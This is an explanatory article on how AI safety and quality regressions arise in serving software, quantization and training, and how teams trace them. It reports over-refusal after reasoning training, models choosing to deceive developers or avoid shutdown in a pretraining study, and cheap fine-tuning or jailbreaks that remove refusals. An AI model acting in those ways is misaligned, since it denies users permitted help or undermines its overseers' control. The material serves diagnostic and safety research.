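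The order of the additions can depend on how busy a server is. Servers process several people's requests together in a batch, and kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, split up the sums differently for different batch sizes (described in detail in *LLM-42*, 2026). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most models, gives exactly the same result when it repeats one matrix multiplication on the same data. Replies vary mainly because the batch size varies. In the lab's experiment, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different replies, according to lecture slides from UNC Charlotte. With "batch-invariant" kernels, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

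These rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so a different first word can turn a refusal into an answer.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how often this happens. In a test of three small models at temperature zero, changing the batch conditions changed the automated label on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed replies and found a real change in behaviour in only 17. Many of the others were reworded refusals that the scoring program had misjudged. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

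Across 15 models, responses to safety prompts were no more likely to change than responses to other questions. The models switched from complying to refusing 159 times and from refusing to complying 81 times. Another test varied the other requests in the batch and found no overall effect, but it could not have detected an effect smaller than about 4.7 percentage points. In that test, 28 of the 31 changes with a clear direction were towards unsafe replies, so the direction may depend on the model and the conditions.

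To check the mechanism, Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose labels had changed. With the standard software, 22 of the labels changed again, and with batch-invariant kernels, none did. This is strong evidence that the standard kernels caused these changes, at least on the one type of chip and serving program tested. But the models were small, one person did the manual review, and the study didn't measure harm in live traffic. A change in batching alone is unlikely to explain why a product suddenly starts complying with many more harmful requests.

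### The same weights in different software

An inference engine is a program that loads a model's weights and generates text with them. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on five engines and a reference program, keeping the prompts and type of chip the same and the temperature at zero. One DeepSeek model's score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, ranged from 61.87% to 78.47% depending on the engine.

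Default settings caused much of this gap. The engine with the lowest score, Ollama, added a start-of-text token to the prompt even when set to send the text unchanged. It also penalised tokens that had already appeared, which harms mathematical work because a model has to repeat numbers as it goes. Removing the extra token raised the DeepSeek model's score by 7.35 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.67. A team can find this kind of cause quickly by comparing the exact tokens and settings that reach the model before and after an update.

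Smaller differences remained after the researchers corrected the defaults. For example, when two tokens had the same score, the engine LMDeploy broke the tie arbitrarily. Switching to a consistent tie-breaking rule lowered the DeepSeek model's result on a science test by 3.54 percentage points, or 7 questions out of 198. None of the numerical shortcuts in the engines consistently raised or lowered scores.

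Pape and colleagues also tried jailbreak prompts on the DeepSeek model, and the success rate varied by 8.9 points between engines. A company that tests a model's safety on one engine and serves it on another could therefore release a less safe product than the one it tested.

Comparisons between engines sometimes involve different model files as well as different software. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) notes that Ollama loads the weights from a different file, which may account for part of a difference. Pape and colleagues also used converted files for two of their engines. Changing only one component of an engine avoids this problem. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that replacing only the part that computes attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another, changed the text of 39% to 55% of replies. Most such changes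 may be harmless, so a team still has to grade the replies.

### Compression to fewer bits

Companies compress models, or "quantize" them, to save memory and computing time. A 4-bit copy of a model rounds each weight to one of 16 values and takes up about a quarter of the space. People often run these copies on phones and laptops, but providers can also serve them from their own machines. Compression usually makes a model less safe, but it can also make it refuse more often, according to the review in *Silent Alarm* (2026).

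Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to a harmful request and let the model continue. In the other, the model answered 400 jailbreak prompts with no such start. These are the changes in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points:

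| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supplied start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the 6.2-point rise and the 10.3-point fall were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Llama's 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so its fall was not clearly an improvement in safety. The rise for Qwen2.5 was based on a language model's grades, while Kaya's own blind labels suggested a rise of 19.4 points, with a wide interval of 6.0 to 33.4.

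Kaya also tested 8-bit copies, which are much closer to the originals. The copies' labels differed from the originals' on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts in the test with a supplied start, but the overall rates didn't change significantly. A single prompt that begins to fail after compression is therefore weak evidence of a regression.

To find out why the 4-bit copies behaved differently, Kaya altered the rounding errors of the two affected models in several ways. Shuffled errors, and random errors of the same size, had an average effect close to zero. Reversing the sign of the errors reversed the direction of the estimated change. With errors half as large, Llama's rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts was still 5.8 points lower, although its ability to predict ordinary text was almost unchanged. The effect on refusals therefore depended on the pattern of the errors, not just their size.

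A team therefore can't judge a compressed model's safety from its number of bits or its scores on ordinary tasks. One 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, caused no significant shift in Qwen2.5 or Llama. Kaya also cites an audit by Kadadekar in which some compressed models' refusal rates changed by up to 57 points, while no Q4_K_M copy changed by more than 3. This makes Q4_K_M a reasonable format to try first, but these results don't guarantee it is safe for other models.

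### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Three faults in Anthropic's serving layer made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The documented regression was in quality, not safety.

| Fault | Started | Known reach | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Corrected routing, deployed from September 4 |
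| High probabilities for unsuitable tokens | August 25 | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, Sonnet 4 until September 2 | Rollback on September 2 |
| Loss of the most probable token | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5 confirmed, Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 suspected | Rollbacks from September 4, then a more exact method |

Anthropic published no percentages for the second and third faults. Its report also gives two dates for the code change behind the third.

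The routing fault sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read up to a million tokens at once. The company doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers to short requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, the system that spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to the million-token servers. The affected share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

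About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Customers who reached Claude through other companies were much less affected. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

Routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next messages were likely to go there too. Suppose 1,000 people each send 50 messages, and 0.8% of the messages go to the wrong servers. If the router chose a server independently for every message, about 330 people would get at least one bad reply, and usually only one. If it always kept a person on the same server, 8 people would get 50 bad replies each and everyone else would get none. The average is the same in both cases, but with sticky routing a few people get many bad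 replies that nobody else can reproduce.

Anthropic's fix separated short and long requests again. It reached all of the company's own platform and Vertex AI by September 16, and Bedrock by September 18. But *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's status page for the incident, had already said on September 9 that the fault was resolved. An investigator matching complaints to dates would therefore need the date of the fix on each platform.

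The second fault was a configuration error on the servers that ran Claude on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A change meant to improve performance occasionally made the model assign a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. A few people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some of the code Claude wrote contained obvious syntax errors. After rolling back the change, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process, but that check would miss an ordinary English word that was wrong in context.

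### How the most probable token disappeared

The third fault was in token selection. After a model calculates the probability of each possible next token, Claude's serving software uses top-p sampling. It selects tokens in order from the most probable until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, then draws one of them at random. This excludes very improbable tokens, which would often be nonsense.

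A large model is spread over many chips, so ranking all the tokens takes time. Anthropic used a faster operation called approximate top-k, which finds the *k* most probable tokens but can make mistakes about the least probable ones. These mistakes should rarely matter, because the software seldom picks those tokens.

In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token was sometimes dropped when the temperature was zero. The model calculated probabilities in bf16, but the chip's vector processor natively uses fp32, a more precise 32-bit format. To save time, the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to fp32. Two steps could then differ on which token was most probable.

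A hypothetical example shows how this kind of mismatch can remove a token. Between 0.5 and 1, bf16 can represent only multiples of 1/256, so if the highest probability is 0.7040 in fp32, its bf16 copy is 0.7031. If one step sets the cutoff at 0.7040 and the next keeps only tokens whose bf16 probability is at least that high, the most probable token is discarded.

Anthropic's engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, after tracing the problem to the mixed precision, they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround. The removal exposed a separate bug in the approximate top-k operation. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

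Losing that token can change a reply drastically. Suppose a chatbot's answer about stopping a medicine begins "You should", and the model gives "not" a probability of 90%, "gradually" 6%, "stop" 3% and all other tokens together 1%. Without "not", the remaining probabilities rise tenfold, so "gradually" has a 60% chance and "stop" a 30% chance. Anthropic has not reported an error of this kind.

The bug was very hard to reproduce because it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code for that model on September 4. Complaints about Opus 3 were also consistent with the bug, so the company rolled back the code for that model on September 12. It never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there too as a precaution.

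Anthropic then switched to exact top-k, which had become fast enough to use, and moved some other calculations to fp32. It also worked with the compiler's developers on a fix. The exact method can slightly change which tokens fall within the top-p threshold, so the company warned that some customers might need to adjust that setting.

### Why the faults looked random

Anthropic's usual checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and an initial release to a small group. The company says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, if Claude makes a syntax error in a program but then notices and corrects it, the program may still pass its tests.

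The small share of affected requests also made the routing fault hard to detect. If 1,000 benchmark questions had gone through the live system in early August, only about 8 would have reached the wrong servers. Even if all 8 answers had been wrong, the score would have fallen by less than one point, a drop that chance could easily explain. A benchmark run on separate test servers would have missed the fault. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

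The three faults also overlapped, with different symptoms on different models and platforms. An Opus 4.1 user might have seen stray characters for a few days, while a Haiku 3.5 user got strange word choices for more than a week. Sonnet 4 users could have encountered two of the faults at once, and possibly all three. On September 2, Anthropic rolled back the change that corrupted tokens, but complaints about routing could continue, so the rollback might have seemed to fail. The company saw negative reports rise sharply on August 29 but didn't immediately connect them with the load-balancing change, because that change had seemed routine.

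OpenAI faced similar complaints about Codex's quality that autumn. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team changed its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the reply. The team also ran evaluations on each type of hardware and removed some older machines that performed slightly worse. An analysis of user retention gave some support to this finding, although people can stop using a product for many reasons.

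The Codex team also found a bug in constrained sampling, a method that limits which tokens a model can choose so that its output follows a required format. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, the bug made the model switch languages mid-answer. The team concluded that several smaller problems and changes in behaviour had contributed to the complaints, and found no single large fault behind them.

### How strong is the link to safety harm?

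There is very little public evidence that serving faults have caused safety harm in deployed products. Neither Anthropic's report nor the Codex report describes a dangerous answer that reached someone because of such a fault. The experiments on engines, batching and compression show that the serving layer can change whether a model refuses a request, but they mostly used small open models and test prompts.

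Harm could still have gone unreported. Anthropic published no refusal rates or safety scores for the affected servers, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude's safety stayed the same. A corrupted answer to a medical question would also be easy to mistake for an ordinary model error. A team investigating a safety regression should therefore check the serving layer, but there are no good public figures on how often the cause is there.

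### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An endpoint is an address to which programs send requests for a model. Two endpoints can offer a model under the same name but run it with different weights, precision or settings. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a way to check for such differences from the replies alone, by sending the same prompts to both endpoints many times and comparing the distributions of replies.

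Their preferred statistic is a version of the maximum mean discrepancy. For one prompt, apart from scaling, it is

*M* = E[*s*(*a*, *a*′)] + E[*s*(*b*, *b*′)] − 2E[*s*(*a*, *b*)].

Here *a* and *a*′ are two replies from the reference endpoint, *b* and *b*′ are two from the endpoint under test, and E means the average over many pairs. The score *s* counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If pairs from the same endpoint match at 20 positions on average and pairs from different endpoints match at 17, *M* is 20 + 20 − 34 = 6. If the two endpoints had identical distributions, the expected value of *M* would be zero.

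To check whether chance could explain the result, the testers average *M* over the prompts and run a permutation test, shuffling the endpoint labels.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies per prompt from each source, the test detected changes such as compression and watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text) with a median probability of 77.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It detected a change from full precision to fp16 much less often, and almost always detected a swap to a model from an unrelated family.

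Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. They flagged the 11 whose replies differed from those of Meta's weights at both full and fp16 precision. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. Liang co-founded the company, but the paper says it had no access to the results before publication.

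A failed test means that the outputs differ, not that they are worse. On programming problems, the statistical distance between endpoints correlated only moderately with the difference in their accuracy. A provider may also have a harmless reason for the change.

The test is also poor at detecting faults that affect only some requests. In experiments in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), when 20% of replies came from a substitute model, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. It would probably have missed Anthropic's routing fault, which affected at most 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

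Newer methods are more sensitive or cheaper:

- *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports a higher detection rate than existing methods when a provider mixes in replies from a 4-bit copy.
- Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, detected a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests. Their test allows for the many legitimate ways to serve the same model, and it met their false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints they tried.
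- *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the token probabilities that some providers return with each reply. It can detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning.
- *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the tokens. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, because a tiny change in the model can then visibly change the output. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best methods that use only tokens.

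Very sensitive tests are useful as a first warning, but a harmless change of hardware may also trigger them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns that a pass doesn't prove the served model is the right one. The test covers only the sampled prompts, so two endpoints that continue encyclopedia articles in the same way might still respond differently to someone in crisis. To look for a safety regression, a team has to include the relevant kinds of conversation and grade the replies as well as compare their wording.

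Outsiders can't get reference weights for a closed model such as Claude, but they can compare its new replies with saved ones, or compare its replies on different platforms. In late August 2025, comparing replies from Anthropic's API and Bedrock could have helped, because the corrupted tokens and the top-k bug didn't affect outside platforms.

The company itself can test each group of servers separately. If Anthropic had sent 250 ordinary Sonnet 4 requests straight to the long-context servers in early August, all 250 would have run under the faulty conditions, compared with only about two of 250 sent through the normal router.

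## Tracing a model cause to training data and rewards

Suppose a team puts the old weights back into its updated chatbot, and the missing warnings about stopping a medicine return. The new weights then carry at least part of the regression, but nobody can read the cause off billions of numbers. The team has to look for it in the data and rewards that produced them, usually in this order:

1. Measure the behaviour on saved checkpoints to find when it appeared.
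2. Compare the training stages on either side of that point.
3. Check whether any reward signal favours the behaviour.
4. Search the training data for examples that teach it.
5. Retrain without the suspected reward or data.

The first four steps take relatively few resources and identify possible causes. The fifth takes a lot of resources, but it tests whether removing a possible cause also removes the behaviour.

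### Comparing checkpoints and stages

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model family. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, releases checkpoints from each stage of training. After pretraining, OLMo 3 splits into an Instruct branch, which answers directly, and a Think branch, which writes out its reasoning first. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning. DPO trains the model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, making the accepted reply more probable relative to the rejected one.

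These are the percentages of harmful requests that got an unsafe final answer on two safety benchmarks:

| Checkpoint | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Think, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 39.0 | 39.0 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.0 | 8.9 | 4.8 | 13.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 15.3 |

On AILuminate, the finished Instruct model gave unsafe answers about twice as often as its earlier checkpoint. Comparing only the first and last rows would miss this increase and show a large improvement. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches, so it is the first stage to investigate.

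On SORRY-Bench, the rate fell, rose during DPO and then fell again, a pattern that can mislead bisection. The team also has to test every checkpoint with the same settings, because settings alone can change the results. When Latif and colleagues turned on the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models without changing the weights, the share of unsafe answers rose at all four model sizes, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points.

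Knowing the stage where a regression began isn't enough to identify its cause. DPO introduces both new data and a new training objective, and either could be responsible. The two branches are even harder to compare because they differ in both data and training objectives, so the higher rates for Think don't show that learning to reason made OLMo less safe.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the most complete trace a company has published, though it covers a harmless stylistic habit rather than a safety regression. It explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

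After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins in the model's responses asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

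The increase with GPT-5.4 was larger, and a second analysis found that the creatures were concentrated in one part of the product. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the chatbot, and one of the options was "Nerdy". It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The rate of mentions per response in Nerdy, relative to the rate everywhere else, was therefore

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78.

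If the goblin mentions had come from a general internet trend, they would have been spread more evenly. The system prompt for Nerdy explained some of the difference, since it included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". But mentions seemed to be increasing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

### Auditing the rewards

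OpenAI then used Codex to compare outputs from reinforcement learning. For each task, it set outputs that mentioned a goblin or gremlin against outputs that didn't, and looked at how each reward signal had scored them. A simple measure for one signal on one dataset is

uplift = average score with the feature − average score without it,

with both averages taken over outputs for the same tasks. One signal stood out. It was the one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, and its uplift for creature words was positive in 76.2% of the datasets.

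OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited or how large the uplift was. A rate of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, 16 of them positive. If the datasets were independent, a neutral reward would produce 16 or more positive results only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Even a small uplift in reward can make a behaviour much more likely. A common form of reinforcement learning penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. In theory, the best policy under that penalty multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(*r*/*β*) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where *r* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. If mentioning a goblin adds 0.1 to the reward and *β* is 0.05, the probability of a goblin reply relative to an otherwise equal reply without one rises by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI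 hasn't published its own.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it didn't explain why the model mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy replies to the model's other replies.

OpenAI also describes how such a habit can reinforce itself. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded replies mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often, and developers reuse some of its replies for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit. In the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

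OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, despite never launching with the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction that began "Never talk about goblins", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

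### What OpenAI observed and what it tested

Most of this evidence is correlational, and each piece has another possible explanation:

| Finding | Kind of evidence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy had 78 times the rate of mentions | Correlation in live use | The prompt, or the interests of people who choose Nerdy |
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Correlation among training outputs | Goblin replies may be more playful in other ways too |
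| Mentions rose with and without the prompt | Comparison with only the prompt changed | A different reward or dataset could have raised both |
| GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained creatures | Data search | The model may have learned the habit elsewhere |
| Mentions fell after Nerdy was retired | Before-and-after comparison | The fall shows what the personality added, with or without the reward |

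The last finding is roughly what one would expect from the other figures. If former Nerdy users got the same kind of replies as everyone else, the overall rate would fall to 33.3 ÷ 97.5, or about 34% of its earlier level. The remaining third would still come from the weights.

In a better reward audit, the team would edit a goblin reply, for example by changing "a little goblin in the code" to "a little bug in the code", and score both versions. If the edited version scored lower, the reward would depend on the goblin itself and not on a generally playful tone.

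The decisive test would be to train the model twice from a checkpoint saved before the Nerdy reward was introduced, using the same data, data order and random seeds but applying the reward in only one run. If mentions of goblins increased only in the run with the reward, both with and without the Nerdy prompt, the reward would be a cause of the habit and of its spread beyond that prompt. Testing the feedback loop would take a second pair of runs, one with the creature passages in the fine-tuning data and one without. OpenAI reports neither experiment. It also removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time, so if a later model stopped mentioning goblins, it would be unclear which change had worked.

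Still, the explanation is convincing because several kinds of evidence agree. It is also better supported than OpenAI's account of the reward change in GPT-4o, for which the company published no audit. A safety regression would be harder to trace this way. A text search can find the word "goblin", but finding a reply that encourages a delusion takes a grader, and the grader's mistakes affect every step of the investigation.

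### How ordinary training weakens safety

Safety can also decline when no reward or example favours unsafe behaviour. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 both became less safe after fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly. The decline was smaller than with examples chosen to make a model unsafe. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 such examples cost less than $0.20 and made it obey nearly any harmful instruction.

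Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why further training can weaken a model's safety. The model may forget its safety training while learning something else, or training on examples that always give a helpful answer may make it less likely to refuse. According to later research reviewed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply and a small part of the weights, so a modest change can undo it.

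*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that refusals can collapse after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, while general ability declines only mildly. A few safety examples can bring the refusals back, which suggests that the model still recognises harmful requests but has stopped acting on that recognition. A team that restores refusals this way has learned how to repair the model, but not which data damaged it.

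The same later training can do more damage to one model than to another. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two versions of a model, labelled "web" and "safety", that differed in the last part of their pretraining. Both then went through identical reinforcement learning on a mathematical task and reached about 40% accuracy, but the "safety" version lost far less of its tendency to refuse. An investigator would be right to attribute the "web" version's drop in refusals to the mathematics training, but the size of that drop also depended on pretraining.

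Later training can cause over-refusal too. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary versions and finds that reasoning training raised accuracy but worsened at least one aspect of trustworthiness. In a test of ethical judgement, models that had learned by imitating written reasoning refused harmless questions far more often.

A search for toxic or dangerous text can therefore find nothing even when the training data caused the regression. It can also flag the wrong examples, because a dataset about dangerous subjects may be full of good refusals. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) separates the subject of the data from what it teaches by training models in pairs on the same prompts, in the same order and with the same random seed. The answers to the harmful prompts complied in one run and refused in the other,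 so any difference between the two models must come from the answers.

### Estimating each example's influence

When a stage contains hundreds of thousands of examples, the team needs some way to decide which to examine first. Training-data attribution estimates how much each example contributed to a particular output. The best-known method uses influence functions, which predict how the model would change if training gave one example slightly more weight:

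*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

Here *z* is a training example and *L*(*z*) is the model's loss on it, which is low when the model predicts the example well. The behaviour under investigation is *f*, for instance the log probability of an unsafe reply. The gradient, ∇, is how a quantity changes as each weight changes. The Hessian, *H*, is how the gradient of the average training loss changes with the weights.

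Suppose a model has a single weight, and increasing it makes the unsafe reply more likely (∇*f* = 2) and lowers the loss on the example (∇*L*(*z*) = −1). If *H* = 4, then *I*(*z*) = −2 × ¼ × (−1) = 0.5. The score is positive because training on this example increases the weight, which makes the unsafe reply more likely. Removing one of *N* examples should change *f* by about −*I*(*z*)/*N*.

In a real model, *H* is too large to compute in full. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Researchers therefore use approximations. The crudest ignores *H* and compares the two gradients directly. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large models.

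Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether these methods find the right examples. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that showed a certain point of grammar or a certain fact. They then kept only the test cases that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong, so they had good reason to believe the removed sentences were responsible for the difference.

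For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the relevant grammar. The share of relevant examples was at most 51% for two other kinds of grammar, 30% for reflexive words such as "himself", and 35% for facts. Many misses were related to the target, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". Keyword search found the reflexives perfectly, so a team should try it first when the behaviour involves distinctive words, as in the goblin case.

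Attribution methods also do worse when many documents teach the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 per fact, it found less than 10%. EK-FAC, which approximates *H* more closely, fell from 70% to 45%. A safety regression may well come from thousands of similar examples, where these methods did worst.

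Yu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the usual loss. Its gradient for each token is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. Once the model has learned a fact and predicts the key word with 99% probability, this factor shrinks that word's gradient to a hundredth of what it would otherwise be, and irrelevant words outweigh it. Using a loss without the factor, and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points on their benchmark.

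Removing training examples with high influence scores may not help. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how often four open models declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used influence scores to pick 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, then retrained each model with those examples deleted or counted twice. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked much better, and better than rewriting the answers in random examples. They saw a similar contrast for safety refusals.

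The rewriting result is useful for repairs but is weaker evidence of what caused the behaviour. The model learns something new from a rewritten example, so the effect of rewriting doesn't show that the original example caused the behaviour. Influence scores are best used to shortlist examples for people to read and test by retraining.

### Retraining without the suspect data

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a real safety regression in OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, through every step from checkpoints to retraining. After supervised fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model almost never complied with the harmful requests in their test. After DPO, it complied 7.6% of the time when the request also contained a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". It still nearly always refused without that instruction, so a test of only plain harmful requests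 would have missed the problem.

The researchers found the behaviour by comparing how the two checkpoints answered real users' prompts and grouping the changes with the DPO examples that seemed to reinforce them. One group contained harmful requests where the accepted reply complied and the rejected one refused. Nobody had included these pairs deliberately. The developers had collected replies from 20 language models, had GPT-4o score them, and accepted the highest-scoring reply to each prompt. For some harmful requests, GPT-4o had given the highest score to a reply that complied.

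To test whether these pairs were to blame, Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,341 pairs in several ways, removed the top of each list, and repeated DPO from the same starting checkpoint. One ranking used gradients, as influence functions do. Another used activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and looked for pairs whose accepted and rejected replies differed in the same way as the model's unsafe and safe replies. In a third, a language model judged how much more toxic the accepted reply was. These are the harmful response rates after retraining, compared with 7.6% for the original model:

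| How they chose the pairs | Cost of ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At random | – | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Gradients | $320 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Activations | $30 | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Toxicity judge | $500 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

The random removals are needed as a control because any change to the data changes the model a little. The original model and the three random-removal models had rates between 6.7% and 8.2%, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. The difference between two single runs would therefore have a standard error of about 1 point. Removing data by activation ranking lowered the rate by 4.8 points, far more than this variation could explain.

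In a second experiment, Xiao and Aranguri swapped the accepted and rejected replies in 30,000 pairs instead of removing the pairs. When they chose the pairs by activation ranking, the harmful rate fell by 78%, to 1.7%. But swapping 30,000 random pairs as a control also lowered it, to 5.0%, so nearly half of the improvement might have come from disrupting DPO in general rather than correcting the bad pairs.

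Removing every pair that involved certain source models was even more effective. Excluding the four models that one ranking had flagged most often worked best, lowering the harmful rate to 1.2%. A team that records where each example came from can test a whole source at once, without having to rank every example correctly.

This is much stronger evidence than a high attribution score, because the behaviour mostly disappeared when the researchers removed the suspected cause. The evidence still covers only one behaviour in one model family, and getting it required access to the data and the intermediate checkpoint. Just comparing removals and swaps took 24 retrained models. Other retraining checks are often much smaller. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports one that used four text samples and removed at most 0.6% of the training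 set.

Retraining without a dataset can make that dataset look harmless when another one causes the same behavior. The team should therefore also add each suspected dataset separately to a training run that contains none of the others.

### When the suspect is the pretraining text

Repeating DPO is cheap compared with repeating pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave worse because their training data contains so much text about AI systems behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. At the $2.50 an hour that Xiao and Aranguri assume, each run would cost around $50,000, for a model far smaller than those in leading products.

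One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more got the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. The researchers then gave each model a choice between a safe action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding a shutdown. These are the shares of misaligned choices before post-training (the fine-tuning that follows pretraining):

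| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

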